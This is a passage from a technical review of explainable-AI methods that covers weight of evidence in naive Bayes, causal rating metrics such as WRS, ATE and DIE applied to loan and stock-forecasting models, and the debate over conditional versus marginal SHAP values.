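Suppose a form records asymmetry twice under different names. The second entry adds no information, so its correct weight is zero. Simply adding the weights counts asymmetry's +1.10 twice, which raises the probability of melanoma from 0.53 to 0.77. Real symptoms rarely duplicate each other exactly, but many provide some of the same information.

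A naive Bayes classifier is a model that assumes the features are independent within each class. With two classes, this assumption makes simple addition exact. With three or more it doesn't, because "not melanoma" is a mixture of different diseases. The figures of 0.2 for asymmetry and 0.4 for bleeding are averages over basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis, and very different diseases can produce the same averages:

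| | Basal cell carcinoma | Actinic keratosis | Melanoma, by adding the weights | Melanoma, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | asymmetry 0.1, bleeding 0.7 | asymmetry 0.3, bleeding 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Case B | asymmetry 0.3, bleeding 0.7 | asymmetry 0.1, bleeding 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

In case A, whether bleeding counts for or against melanoma depends on the order in which the doctor considers the features. Once the doctor knows that the lesion is asymmetric, the main alternative to melanoma is actinic keratosis, which rarely bleeds, so bleeding has a weight of +0.18 instead of −0.29. If the doctor starts with bleeding, its weight is −0.29 and the weight of asymmetry rises to +1.57. The total is +1.28 in both orders. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that the order of the features matters,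 and suggests estimating the probabilities over random orders to reduce the problem. A tool that lists bleeding as evidence against melanoma may therefore be showing only one of several defensible answers.

Comparing melanoma with one rival at a time avoids the mixture of rivals. *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* (Good, 2003) describes weights as mainly a way to discriminate between pairs of hypotheses. For a pair, naive Bayes makes the sum of the weights exact again. In case A, bleeding is evidence against melanoma when the rival is basal cell carcinoma (−0.85), but evidence for melanoma when the rival is actinic keratosis (+1.10). These two weights would help a doctor more than the single weight of −0.29.

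The mixture can also break Le and colleagues' rule that, among classes with equal prior probabilities, the prediction is the one with the largest total weight. Suppose asymmetry and bleeding have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 under melanoma, 0.8 and 0.3 under basal cell carcinoma, and 0.1 and 0.9 under actinic keratosis. If a lesion shows both features, melanoma is narrowly the most probable diagnosis, at 0.43 against 0.41 for basal cell carcinoma. But melanoma's total weight is −0.08 and that of basal cell carcinoma is +0.13, so a user who adds up the weights on the screen will not always find the most probable class.

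### Where the probabilities come from

A naive Bayes classifier contains P(x | h) for every feature. Le and colleagues trained one on house sales, so their weights describe how features relate to prices in the sales data. Most other models map features directly to an output without calculating P(x | h). For these, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues fit a second model that estimates P(x | h) from the original model's predictions, not the true labels. The hypothesis "melanoma" then means "the model labels this image melanoma", and +1.10 means that asymmetry is three times as common among images with that label as among the rest.

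The formula therefore gives evidence about the patient in one case and about the model in the other. This difference is easy to miss because the bars on the screen can look identical.

To test the estimates, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues used a model whose true weights they could calculate. The errors shrank with more samples and grew with more features. Both the model and the estimator assumed that features are independent. The test therefore could not measure how much error this assumption causes when it is false, which is a serious gap for anyone using the method on medical data.

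Long lists of features and classes are easier to understand in groups. In their 2019 paper, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues grouped 30 measurements of breast tissue into ten attributes. For one sample, the base rate, radius and area counted slightly against cancer, but the concavity and compactness of the cells counted strongly for it, and the model predicted cancer. When there are many classes, the method rules them out in stages. It might first show why the model favours viral over bacterial diseases, and then why it favours flu over other viruses. By Good's rule of thumb, a weight deserves attention if it is above 2 or below −2, which multiplies or divides the odds by more than seven.

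SHAP splits up the model's output for one case, whereas the weight of evidence compares how probable the case's features are under different classes. The two are equivalent for some simple models, such as logistic regression, but not in general.

### Letting the user discount evidence

To let a clinician ignore misleading evidence such as dense hair, Le and colleagues give each feature an importance γ (gamma):

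total = γ₁ × woe(h | x₁) + γ₂ × woe(h | x₂) + …

When every γ is 1, this is the ordinary sum. Suppose hair adds +0.69 to the +0.81 from asymmetry and bleeding, for a total of +1.50. Setting hair's γ to 0 returns the total to +0.81, as if nobody had recorded the hair. Setting it to 0.5 counts half of hair's weight, which expresses partial distrust of the feature, but the total is then no longer what Bayes' rule gives for the stated probabilities. The formula also does not determine how much distrust is right.

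The house-price experiment shows how this can go wrong. Le and colleagues told participants that construction quality, age and location mattered more than the kitchen, fireplaces and air conditioning because the first three are harder to fix. That difference may matter to a buyer, but the participants' task was to estimate the price. A feature that is easy to change can still be good evidence of what a house sold for, and its weight already measures how good that evidence is. Discounting a feature makes sense when the user has reason to think its weight is wrong, as with the hair.

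### Evidence from images and movements

A single pixel is not useful evidence on its own, so a tool for images must first find larger features. *Visual Evaluative AI* does this in two ways. The first version finds recurring visual patterns without naming them, and shows the doctor the relevant part of the image beside five training images with the same pattern. The second uses 12 named concepts, such as "irregular streaks" and "blue whitish veil", learned from a separate set of labelled images. In both versions, the weight of evidence replaces the final layer of the image classifier, so the tool makes its prediction from the same evidence it shows.

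This reduces accuracy only a little. The developers tested it on 140 images using the F1 score, which combines how many cases of a disease a model finds with how often it is right when it names that disease. With their best network, the original model scored 80.3, the version with eight unnamed patterns 80.6 and the version with named concepts 79.5. With the other two networks, the new versions scored up to four points lower than the original. The developers take the similar performance as a sign that the evidence is accurate, but this support is only indirect. A doctor reads the weights one by one, and errors in individual weights can cancel out in the total.

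In other tasks the evidence arrives over time. Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues (2025), in *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition*, work with software that infers where someone is heading from their movements. The software already produces a probability for each destination after each move. To get a weight, they subtract the prior log odds from the log odds after the move. In their example, a car turns right and then passes the turn-off for the gas station:

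| Destination | Moves 1 and 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move 5 | Move 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket | 0 | +0.22 | +0.26 | +0.51 | +0.64 |
| Gas station | 0 | +0.22 | +0.26 | +0.09 | −0.11 |
| Park | 0 | −0.33 | −0.56 | −0.67 | −0.76 |

To keep the explanation short, the method picks the move with the highest weight as the best evidence for a destination and the move with the largest drop in weight as the best evidence against it. For the park, the largest drop comes at move 3, the right turn. For the supermarket, the highest weight is at move 6. But each weight in the table is the total shift since the start of the journey, and move 6 added only 0.13 to the supermarket's total, while move 5 added 0.25. Picking the largest rise would have been consistent with how the method picks negative evidence, and would have selected move 5, which is more informative.

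### Pros and cons from attribution scores

Some tools sort existing attribution scores instead of calculating the weight of evidence. Kornowicz did so with SHAP values. In *An approach to Evaluative AI through Large Language Models*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues combine SHAP with two other methods, LIME and ELI5, in a framework called EADS. Each method scores every feature for every class. A score above 0.10 makes the feature a "pro", a score below −0.10 makes it a "con", and anything in between is neutral. A language model then presents the sorted features in conversation.

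EADS also calculates how much the three methods agree. In an example with iris flowers, two methods classified petal length as a con for the species setosa and one classified it as neutral, which gave a consensus of 77%. That figure is too high because the formula divides by 3, the number of categories, instead of 2, the distance between the two ends of the scale. Ermellino and colleagues adopt rules under which a group split evenly between pro and con should score zero, but their formula would give it about 42%. Dividing by 2 lowers the consensus in the iris example to 63%.

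Even a correct consensus score would measure agreement between the methods, not the strength of the evidence. All three methods analyse the same model, so they can agree perfectly about a model that is wrong. Sorting also loses information, since scores of 0.11 and 0.90 both become a "pro". However, EADS works with any model that gives a score for each class, and it doesn't require an estimate of P(x | h). Ermellino and colleagues warn that the output becomes overwhelming as the number of features and classes grows.

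### Arguments instead of probabilities

In all these tools, evidence bears directly on the final answer. Medical reasoning often has steps in between, as when a test result supports a diagnosis and the diagnosis supports a treatment. The argument network that Yin and colleagues proposed in August 2026 can represent such chains. Every piece of evidence and every hypothesis gets an initial weight between 0 and 1, and each arrow of support or attack also has a weight. The software then works through the network, raising or lowering each item's strength according to its supporters and attackers, and ranks the hypotheses by their final strength.

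There are several rules for combining strengths. A simple rule, for illustration, subtracts the attackers' strength from the supporters' strength. If the result is positive, the item moves toward 1 by that fraction of the remaining distance. If it is negative, the item moves toward 0 in the same way. Let every item start at a strength of 0.5 and every arrow have a weight of 1. A positive virus test supports viral pneumonia, which rises to 0.75, and attacks bacterial pneumonia, which falls to 0.25. Viral pneumonia supports antiviral drugs and bacterial pneumonia attacks them, so the strength of the antiviral option rises to 0.75. If a doctor distrusts the test and lowers its starting strength to 0.2, the antiviral option ends at 0.6 instead.

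The main attraction is this ability to challenge any part of the network. Yin and colleagues set out seven principles that a ranking should satisfy. For example, new evidence in favour of a hypothesis should never lower its rank, and two hypotheses with the same evidence and the same initial weights should rank equally. Several existing rules meet the first four principles, but it is still unclear whether they meet the fifth, that small changes in the evidence should not disrupt the whole ranking.

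The drawback is that the numbers can no longer be read as probabilities. With enough records, anyone can check whether asymmetry is three times as common in melanomas, but it is much harder to say what evidence would justify giving the arrow from "cough" to "asthma" a weight of 0.7 rather than 0.4. In Yin and colleagues' example, every initial weight is 0.5 and every arrow has a weight of 1, so the ranking depends entirely on which arrows they drew. Their position paper makes a reasonable case for using networks when evidence has several steps, but it doesn't test whether the resulting rankings are good.

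### How far to trust the number

Evidence can point the wrong way even when every probability is correct. A fair die still shows a six once in six throws on average, and each six doubles the odds that it is loaded. Turing worked out that when many small weights of evidence add up to a roughly normal distribution, the variance of the total is twice its average, measured in natural logarithms. If the evidence for the true hypothesis averages +2, its standard deviation is also 2. The total will then be negative about 16% of the time and −2 or lower about 2.3% of the time.

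Software introduces further errors because it has to learn the probabilities from limited data and usually assumes independence. Users could not have told from a list of weights that the evidence was misleading for the expensive house, where all of it favoured "medium".

A weight also reflects an association, not the effect of changing a feature. The hypothetical bank model ignores the loan amount and favours younger applicants, but small loans make up 70 of its 120 approvals and 30 of its 80 rejections. Asking for a small loan therefore has a weight of +0.44 in favour of approval, even though an older applicant who asked for less would get the same decision.

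## How does a causal model turn a user's question into a number?

To know what would happen if they asked for a smaller loan, applicants need an estimate of cause and effect, which a weight of +0.44 in favour of small loans doesn't provide. Lakkaraju and colleagues produce such an estimate with a workflow they call rating-driven explanation, which grew out of their earlier work on grading AI models for bias and instability. The user names a cause, an outcome and a possible confounder, adopts a causal diagram, picks a metric and computes it. The user then compares the result with the scores of two artificial models, one random and one deliberately biased.

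### Three variables and three arrows

The workflow uses the term "treatment" (T), from medical trials, for the supposed cause. In the loan example, T is the amount, the outcome (O) is the risk score, and the protected attribute (Z) is either age or personal status and sex.

In the loan diagram, the arrow from T to O represents the user's hypothesis. The arrow from Z to O exists if the model scores age groups differently even when they ask for the same amount. The arrow from Z to T depends on the applicants, not the model, and exists if older people tend to ask for larger or smaller loans than younger people. When both arrows from Z exist, age is a confounder, and statisticians call the route between T and O through age a backdoor path.

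In *ARC*, Lakkaraju, Valluru and colleagues present a web tool for setting up such a test without programming. Users choose the treatment, outcome, protected attribute, models and metrics, and can upload their own data, but the shape of the diagram is fixed. The developers argue that this lets people investigate a well-defined question without first working out every causal relationship in the data, and that experts can refine the diagram. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani et al. propose learning the diagram instead, by querying the model. Their method allows for unmeasured confounders and separates features that change the predictions from features that are only correlated with them.

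### Testing for a difference between groups

An invented bank can illustrate all three metrics. It receives 200 applications, half from young people and half from older ones. Its model, unlike the invented model in the earlier examples, favours older applicants and also gives some weight to the amount.

| | Small loans: requests | Small loans: approvals | Large loans: requests | Large loans: approvals |
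|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 20 | 10 (50%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| Older | 80 | 64 (80%) | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| All | 100 | 74 (74%) | 100 | 46 (46%) |

The weighted rejection score (WRS) measures whether outcomes differ between groups. For each pair of groups, the software runs a t-test, which divides the difference between the two averages by its standard error. It does this at three confidence levels and adds a weight whenever the test rejects the assumption that the averages are equal:

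WRS = 1 × (rejections at 95%) + 0.8 × (rejections at 75%) + 0.6 × (rejections at 60%).

The invented model approves 42 of the 100 young applicants and 78 of the 100 older ones. The t-value is about 5.6, far above the threshold for all three levels, so the WRS is 2.4, the maximum for one pair. This shows that the age groups fare differently, but not why. Of the 36-point gap, 30 points arise because the model approves older applicants more often than young ones who request the same amount. The other 6 arise because older applicants ask for small loans more often, and the model is more likely to approve small loans.

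The low confidence levels make the score very sensitive. At the 60% level, a t-test rejects equality by chance in 40% of cases where the groups are equal, so a model that treats the groups equally would average a WRS of about 0.5 per pair. The score also depends on the size of the dataset, so it is best read as a measure of how easy the difference is to detect. With a million applicants, a one-point gap in approval rates would score the full 2.4, the same as the 36-point gap here.

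The published weights also don't quite match the published results. In *On Creating a Causally Grounded Usable Rating Method for Assessing the Robustness*, Lakkaraju, Kaur and colleagues (2025) applied the score to stock forecasts, with three pairs in each comparison. Their most biased models score 6.9, which no combination of the published weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 can produce, though weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.6 would. The discrepancy hardly affects how the models rank, but anyone trying to reproduce the scores will run into it.

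### From the raw gap to the adjusted effect

Jack's question is about the loan amount, so he needs the average treatment effect (ATE):

ATE = E[O | do(T = t)] − E[O | do(T = 0)].

E stands for the average, t for the new value of the treatment and 0 for the value it is compared with. In the invented bank example, t stands for a small loan and 0 for a large one.

The raw approval rates are 74% for small loans and 46% for large ones, a gap of 28 points. But 80 of the 100 people who asked for small loans are older, compared with 20 of the 100 who asked for large ones. Within each age group, small loans are approved 10 points more often than large ones (50% against 40% for younger applicants, and 80% against 70% for older ones). The adjusted effect is therefore 10 points, and the other 18 points of the raw gap come from the age difference between the two groups of applicants.

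Comparing people of the same age is easy when there are two age groups. It becomes difficult when the user wants to hold sex, marital status and exact age constant, because hardly any two applicants will match on all three. Lakkaraju and colleagues use two standard methods to handle this.

**Propensity score matching** replaces all the confounders with one number, the probability that a person with those characteristics receives the treatment. Here the treatment is asking for a small loan, and the score is 0.2 for a young applicant and 0.8 for an older one. The software pairs each person who asked for a small loan with someone who had the same score but asked for a large one. Only 20 older applicants asked for large loans, so each is matched with four people. The approval rate is 74% for the 100 small-loan applicants and 64% for their matches, which gives the same effect of 10 points.

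In this example, asking for a small loan helps both age groups equally. When the effect differs between groups, a user needs to know which applicants the average covers. Suppose the model approved 90% of small loans for older applicants instead of 80%. A small loan would then raise the approval rate by 20 percentage points for older applicants and 10 for young ones. The average effect over all 200 applicants would be 15 points, but the matching just described would give 18, because it averages over the people who asked for small loans, most of whom are older.

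**G-computation** predicts what would happen to everyone under each value of the treatment. The analyst first fits a statistical model that predicts the outcome from the treatment and the confounders. The software then sets every applicant's loan to "small", averages the predicted outcomes, and does the same for "large". In the example, the averages are 65% and 55%, and the difference is again 10 percentage points.

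This method also works for a continuous treatment such as the loan amount, which the user can halve for every applicant. Lakkaraju and colleagues make the predictions with a SuperLearner, which combines several non-linear models, because the linear regression in their group's earlier work could miss curved relationships. The SuperLearner approximates the bank's model, but someone with access to the bank's model could rerun it directly instead.

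### Measuring the distortion

The third metric, deconfounded impact estimation (DIE), measures how far the confounder distorts the comparison. In the August 2025 version of their paper, Lakkaraju and colleagues defined it as

DIE % = | |raw effect| − |adjusted effect| | × 100.

For the invented bank, this is |0.28 − 0.10| × 100 = 18. Despite the percent sign, this is a difference in percentage points. The revised version of January 2026 divides the difference by the adjusted effect, which makes it a true percentage. The bank then scores 180%, because the distortion is 1.8 times the size of the effect. The algorithm in the appendix still calculates the difference in points, so anyone who quotes a DIE figure should say which definition they used.

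Neither definition works in every case. In the earlier example of a model that ignores the loan amount, the raw gap was 20 points and the adjusted effect was zero. The old definition gives 20, but the new one requires dividing by zero. The new definition would also give a very large percentage for a model with a tiny adjusted effect, because it divides by that effect.

The absolute values in the 2025 formula cause a more serious problem. Suppose the invented model stays the same, but now 80 of the 100 young applicants ask for small loans and 80 of the 100 older ones ask for large loans. The raw approval rates become 56% for small loans and 64% for large ones. Asking for a small loan now appears to lower the chance of approval by 8 points, although it still raises it by 10 for applicants of either age. Age, the confounder, has shifted the comparison by 18 points and reversed its direction.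 But the formula takes the difference between 8 and 10 and gives a DIE of 2, which suggests almost no distortion. The appendix algorithm keeps the signs and gives 18.

DIE also depends on both how biased the model is and who applies for which loan. In the invented bank, the model favours older applicants by 30 points at either amount, and older people make up 80% of small-loan applicants but only 20% of large-loan applicants. The 18 points come from multiplying the model's bias by the difference in those shares, 30 × (0.8 − 0.2). If both age groups asked for the same mix of loans, DIE would be zero even though the model still favoured older people by 30 points. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore use the WRS when the treatment is spread evenly across groups. DIE is more informative for comparing models on the same applicants, because the mix of loans is then the same for each model.

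### The random and biased baselines

A WRS of 3.9 means little to someone who has never seen another one, so the workflow scores the two artificial models on the same data. The slides for a dissertation proposal by Lakkaraju (2025), in *Rating AI Models for Robustness through a Causal Lens*, give an example with four classifiers:

| Model | Raw score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0 | 1 |
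| Random model | 1.6 | 2 |
| Random forest | 3.9 | 3 |
| Biased model | 4.6 | 4 |

The software turns scores into ratings by sorting the models by score and dividing the list into as many levels as the user wants. The ratings are easy to read, but they don't show how far apart the scores are. The random forest is one level away from both baselines, yet its raw score is only 0.7 below the biased model's and 2.3 above the random model's. A rating also depends on which other models are in the list. If someone adds several worse models, a model can move up a level even though its behaviour hasn't changed. For a regulator such as Maya, the raw scores are more useful than the rating when shown beside those of the two baselines.

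### The credit tests

The German Credit data record 20 features for each applicant. For the causal estimates, Lakkaraju and colleagues use only the treatment, age, and personal status and sex, with good or bad risk as the outcome. They assume the same confounders for the loan's duration as for its amount. The case study uses two models, a logistic regression and a random forest.

| Hypothesis | Average change in score | Their conclusion |
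|---|---|---|
| Halving the amount improves the chance of approval | +0.06 | A smaller loan helps only marginally |
| Halving the duration improves the chance of approval | +0.097 | A shorter loan may help slightly |
| Doubling age reduces the chance of approval | −0.35 | The model may be biased against older applicants |

All three results are in the predicted direction. The age effect is by far the largest, at more than a third of the 0-to-1 scale. But doubling an applicant's age is a drastic change, since it turns a 50-year-old into a 100-year-old.

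The meaning of the numbers for applicants depends on what the score is. Lakkaraju and colleagues define the outcome as 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. With that definition, +0.06 means six more approvals per 100 applicants. But they describe the results as changes in a "risk score", which could also be the model's estimated probability that an applicant is a good risk. An average rise of 0.06 in that probability might change a few decisions or none, depending on how many applicants were just below the cut-off.

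It would also be premature to advise applicants to shorten their loans rather than borrow less on the basis of the small gap between 0.097 and 0.06. The results don't show whether that gap would hold in another sample of applicants. Larger loans also usually run longer, and duration is not among the assumed confounders of the amount, so part of the 0.06 may be an effect of duration.

The 2025 definition also put absolute-value bars around the average treatment effect, which would turn the −0.35 for age into +0.35. This works for rating a model's stability, where any change in the output is unwelcome, and the group's forecasting paper uses the same formula for that purpose. But testing a hypothesis such as "doubling age reduces the chance of approval" requires the sign, which the bars remove. Lakkaraju and colleagues reported signed results despite their definition, and their 2026 revision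 resolves the contradiction by defining the effect with a sign.

The random forest is more accurate than the logistic regression but shows more confounding bias. Both models scored the same applicants, so the difference probably reflects how heavily each relies on the protected attributes. In *ARC*, where the treatment is a low, medium or high amount, logistic regression was the most balanced model on the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both accuracy and robustness.

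### A forecasting test

In the second case study, Amanda, a data scientist, has to choose a stock price forecasting model for her team. She knows that price data often have gaps. She wants to know how accurate each model is, whether its errors differ between companies, and what happens if a price is missing or is replaced with a zero.

The data are daily prices from March 2023 to April 2024 for six companies: Meta, Google, Pfizer, Merck, Wells Fargo and Citigroup. Each model sees 80 days of prices and predicts the next 20. The outcome is the largest error in those 20 days, because Lakkaraju and colleagues want to capture the worst case. The treatment is the fault in the data. They delete every 80th price or set it to zero, which puts one fault into each 80-day window. The company takes the place of the protected attribute. (It needs no legal protection, but Amanda doesn't want a model that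 works for Meta and fails for Merck.)

Amanda's candidates are MOMENT, a large model pretrained on time series; Gemini, Google's general-purpose model; and ARIMA, a classical statistical method. Lakkaraju, Kaur and colleagues tested all three on the same stock data. The table gives the effect of each fault on the worst error, in dollars, after matching by company. Each value is the largest effect calculated across several resampled versions of the data.

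| Model | One price missing | One price set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (numbers only) | 7.06 | 10.41 |
| ARIMA | 7.42 | 59.80 |
| MOMENT | 10.87 | 15.33 |
| Random model | 16.63 | 15.36 |
| Biased model | 0 | 0 |

The most useful finding for Amanda is that ARIMA handles a missing price about as well as Gemini does, but a single zero changes ARIMA's worst error by almost $60. If she chooses ARIMA, she should leave missing prices blank.

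The results for the two artificial models are a reason to read the other figures with caution. The random model draws its predictions from each company's price range, and its average accuracy was practically the same with and without the faults. The faults should have no effect on it, yet it scores between 15 and 17. Those scores must be mostly noise, made worse by keeping the largest of several estimates. MOMENT's score of 15.33 is similar. It may still reflect a real effect, because MOMENT's errors vary less than the random model's, but the table alone isn't enough to tell.

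The biased model ignores the prices. Its error is fixed at 0 for Meta, 200 for Google and more for the other companies. Since no fault in the data can affect it, it earns the best possible score for stability, and a user who looked only at this column would pick the worst forecaster in the list. When Lakkaraju, Kaur and colleagues matched by industry instead of company, the same model scored about 100, although the true effect is still zero. Matching by industry allows the software to pair Meta with Google, and it then counts the difference between the companies as an effect of the fault.

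A model can also do well on one metric and badly on another. With a zero in the data, ARIMA is the least stable of the forecasters but has by far the lowest WRS for differences between companies, at 0.6 against 6.9 for MOMENT. The zeros also raise the standard deviation of ARIMA's percentage error (measured on a scale from 0 to 2) from 0.037 to 0.282. A t-test is less able to detect differences in such noisy data, so ARIMA may appear fair because it has become unreliable for every company.

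Confounding does not arise naturally in this experiment, because the researchers decide which windows get a fault. To study it, they resampled the data so that, for example, faulty windows were twice as likely as clean ones for Meta. They then compared the effects before and after matching, using a version of DIE that they call PIE %. Like DIE, PIE % multiplies a difference by 100, which turns approval rates into percentage points but dollars into cents. Phi-3, a Microsoft model, has an average PIE of 2,678 "%", so matching changed the estimated effect by about $27 on average.

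The biased model doesn't always score highest, although it is meant to represent the maximum bias on this scale. With missing prices and the company as the confounder, its PIE is 1,847, while Phi-3's is 4,064. The baselines are still useful reference points, even though a model can score beyond them.

### Matching the question to the method

Because the framework keeps SHAP and counterfactuals alongside the causal metrics, Lakkaraju and colleagues provide a guide that matches users' questions with methods and notes the weakness of each. Its main entries are:

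| Question | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Do outcomes differ between groups? | WRS | Can't identify the cause of a difference |
| Does changing an input change the output? | ATE | Averages over people who may respond differently |
| Does a protected attribute distort that effect? | DIE | Needs a causal model and an uneven spread of the treatment |
| How does the output vary with one feature? | Partial dependence plot, which shows the average output for each value of the feature | Unreliable when features are correlated |
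| What contributed most to this output? | SHAP | Can be unstable when features interact |
| What is the smallest change that would flip the decision? | Counterfactual explanation | May suggest unrealistic inputs |
| Do the errors look like bias or like chance? | Random and biased baselines | Artificial models may not resemble real failures |

The first three rows suit hypotheses about groups or averages. The guide recommends following up an average with SHAP to see how much the effect varies between cases. A user can also reverse this order. In another of the stock scenarios, an investor named Jane starts with SHAP to find out why the model predicts that Google's price will fall, then asks what the forecast would be if the most influential past price were $100 lower. After noticing that the model makes different errors for two companies with similar trends, she uses the ratings to check whether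 such disparities are widespread.

The guide is sensible, but it leaves the hardest step to the user. A user who asks whether the model is unfair to older applicants could reasonably choose the WRS, the ATE of age or DIE. For the invented bank, the WRS is 2.4, the effect of age at a given loan amount is 30 points, and DIE is 18 or 180%. The 30-point effect is the best answer, but the user has to understand all three metrics to see why.

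### What the results leave out

The credit tests give single numbers without confidence intervals or significance tests. This matters less if the user only wants to know how the model treats these 1,000 applicants and trusts the SuperLearner's predictions. A bank or regulator will usually want to generalise to future applicants, which requires confidence intervals.

*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) illustrates what such a range adds. It describes an audit that tests for a forbidden direct effect of sex on an outcome, with a compliance limit of 0.05. The auditors calculate a 95% confidence interval, then recalculate it assuming progressively stronger unmeasured confounders. Even at the strongest setting, the lower end of the interval is about 0.21, which is above the limit, so they can reject the objection that the violation is due to chance or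 a modest hidden confounder. The +0.06 for halving the loan amount has no such range, so it remains open to both objections.

Checking one estimation method against another also takes little extra work. *CauSec* (2026), a study of what drives the performance of tools that scan software for security flaws, first estimates each effect with propensity score matching. It then repeats the estimate with two other methods, one of which combines a model of the treatment with a model of the outcome, and checks whether the results agree in direction and size. It also deliberately perturbs the data to test whether the estimate is stable. Lakkaraju and colleagues already have matching and G-computation available, so they could report both estimates for the same categorical treatment.

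They have not tested hypothesis-driven explanations with users either, and the 2026 revision still lists user studies as future work. The closest evidence comes from the forecasting paper, in which Lakkaraju, Kaur and colleagues asked 26 people from universities and industry to compare six forecasting models. Participants first ranked the models from graphs and error statistics, then saw the rating method's rankings. They rated how hard it was to compare the models in each format, from 1 (most difficult) to 5.

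| Task | Graphs | Rankings | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness when a price is set to zero | 2.70 | 3.23 | 0.030 |
| Robustness when a price is halved | 2.65 | 3.07 | 0.059 |
| Fairness between industries | 2.54 | 2.92 | 0.12 |

The researchers counted p-values below 0.1 as significant and concluded that the rankings made it easier to compare robustness, but not fairness. Only the first result meets the usual threshold of 0.05. Everyone also saw the graphs first, so some of the improvement may come from practice, and it is to be expected that a finished ranking is easier to read than a set of graphs. Participants' own rankings agreed closely with the method's for zeros (a correlation of 0.91) but hardly at all for halved prices (0.14). The researchers suggest that a halved price is harder to spot. The study is about receiving a rating, which is closer to being given a fixed explanation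 than to testing a claim of one's own.

Later work has mostly extended the ratings to new data. In *On Identifying Why and When Foundation Models Perform Well on Time-Series Forecasting*, Widener, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2025) combined the ratings with standard explanation methods on data from finance, energy, transport and car sales. They found that gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, consistently beat large pretrained models where the data were volatile or sparse, such as demand for car parts. The pretrained models did better only where the data were stable or followed a trend. The abstract of Lakkaraju's dissertation, *Rating AI Models for Robustness through a Causal Lens* (2026), reports that in user studies the ratings reduced the effort of understanding a model's behaviour and helped people build efficient chatbots out of several models. *ARC*'s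 developers still plan to study how practitioners interpret its causal ratings.

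## Which effect is being measured, and what if the causal assumptions are wrong?

Lakkaraju and colleagues report effects for loan amount and age that depend on a causal diagram they assumed. An effect estimated this way can mislead a user if it isn't the kind of effect the user has in mind, or if the diagram is wrong.

### Three things "income matters" can mean

In a hypothetical example, a bank's model scores applicants only by their savings. Applicants also report their income, but the model does not use it. Each extra unit of income adds 0.5 units to a person's savings on average, and each unit of savings adds one point to the score.

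Whether income matters in this model depends on which quantity is measured. The direct effect of income is the change in the score when someone edits only the income on the form, which is 0 here. The total effect is the change in the score when a person's income changes and everything that income influences changes with it. One more unit of income brings 0.5 more units of savings, so the total effect is 0.5. The association is the average difference in score between applicants whose incomes differ by one unit. It is also 0.5, because savings depend on income.

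The total effect differs from the association if the causal direction is reversed. Suppose savings increase income through interest and dividends. Applicants with higher incomes still have more savings, but a pay rise doesn't increase their savings, so the total effect of income is 0. The same is true if income and savings don't affect each other but both increase with age.

| Effect of one more unit of income on the score | Income raises savings | Savings raise income | Age raises both |
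|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total effect | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Association | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three situations can produce exactly the same records of income and savings. When they do, even unlimited data on the two features would not be enough to determine the total effect. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) presents a similar set of diagrams, with a fourth in which the two features influence each other.

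### When there is confounding to remove

The direct effect is the easiest of the three to find. The user edits the income, runs the model again and compares the scores. No confounder can distort this comparison, because the user chose the new value and the form is the model's only input.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make this argument precise by treating an applicant's real income and the income entered into the model as two separate variables. They are normally equal, but an edit breaks the link between them. If T is the set of edited features and f is the model, then

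E[output | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, other features)],

where the other features keep the values they usually have in the data. The only causal knowledge this requires is that a model's inputs cause its output, which is true of any program. How income, savings and age influence each other in the real world makes no difference.

Adjustment is necessary when a user has only records of past decisions and cannot run the model. It is also needed to estimate the total effect, which depends on how the features influence one another. Sani et al. point to a third case, in which the explanation uses features that are not the model's inputs. A user can overwrite a pixel in a photograph of a skin lesion, but cannot add "irregular streaks" without changing many pixels at once. Anything that usually appears with streaks in the images can then confound the comparison.

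The credit tests fall between these cases because Lakkaraju and colleagues had the models but estimated the effects statistically. They did not adjust for duration, so their estimate of the effect of credit amount may include part of the effect of duration.

Whether this is an error depends on the question. If a smaller loan leads the applicant to choose a shorter term, the change in duration is part of the total effect. But if applicants first decide how long they can keep paying, and this limits how much they borrow, duration is a confounder and its contribution should be removed. The result is not the direct effect in either case.

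Lakkaraju and colleagues also recommend using the average treatment effect instead of a partial dependence plot when confounders are present. To draw such a plot, the software sets a feature to the same value in every record, runs the model, averages the outputs, and repeats this for other values. Their advice is unnecessary for a claim about a feature's direct effect on the output of a model that the user can run. The plot comes from interventions on the inputs, so confounding does not affect it.

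### Should an ignored feature get any credit?

The same ambiguity has caused a long dispute about SHAP. To score a feature, SHAP computes the model's average output when only some of an applicant's features are known, which requires filling in the rest. It can draw the missing values from all applicants, regardless of the known values, which gives marginal (also called interventional) Shapley values, or only from applicants who share the known values, which gives conditional Shapley values.

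Janzing and colleagues show the difference with a model that has two yes-or-no features, coded 1 and 0. The output equals the first feature, and the model ignores the second. In the data, the two features are always equal and each value is equally common, so the average output is 0.5. For a case where both are 1, the conditional method works like this:

1. If the second feature is considered first, learning that it is 1 reveals that the first is 1 as well. The expected output rises from 0.5 to 1, and the second feature gets a credit of 0.5.
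2. If the second feature is considered after the first, it adds nothing and gets 0.
3. The average of the two is 0.25.

The ignored feature therefore gets half the total credit. With the marginal method, it gets 0 in both orders. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the conditional method wrongly treats observing a value as equivalent to setting it.

Lundberg and Lee, who invented SHAP, defined it with conditional averages but approximated these with marginal ones, which are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argued that SHAP should have been defined with marginal averages in the first place. They wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve the software by bringing it closer to the original definition.

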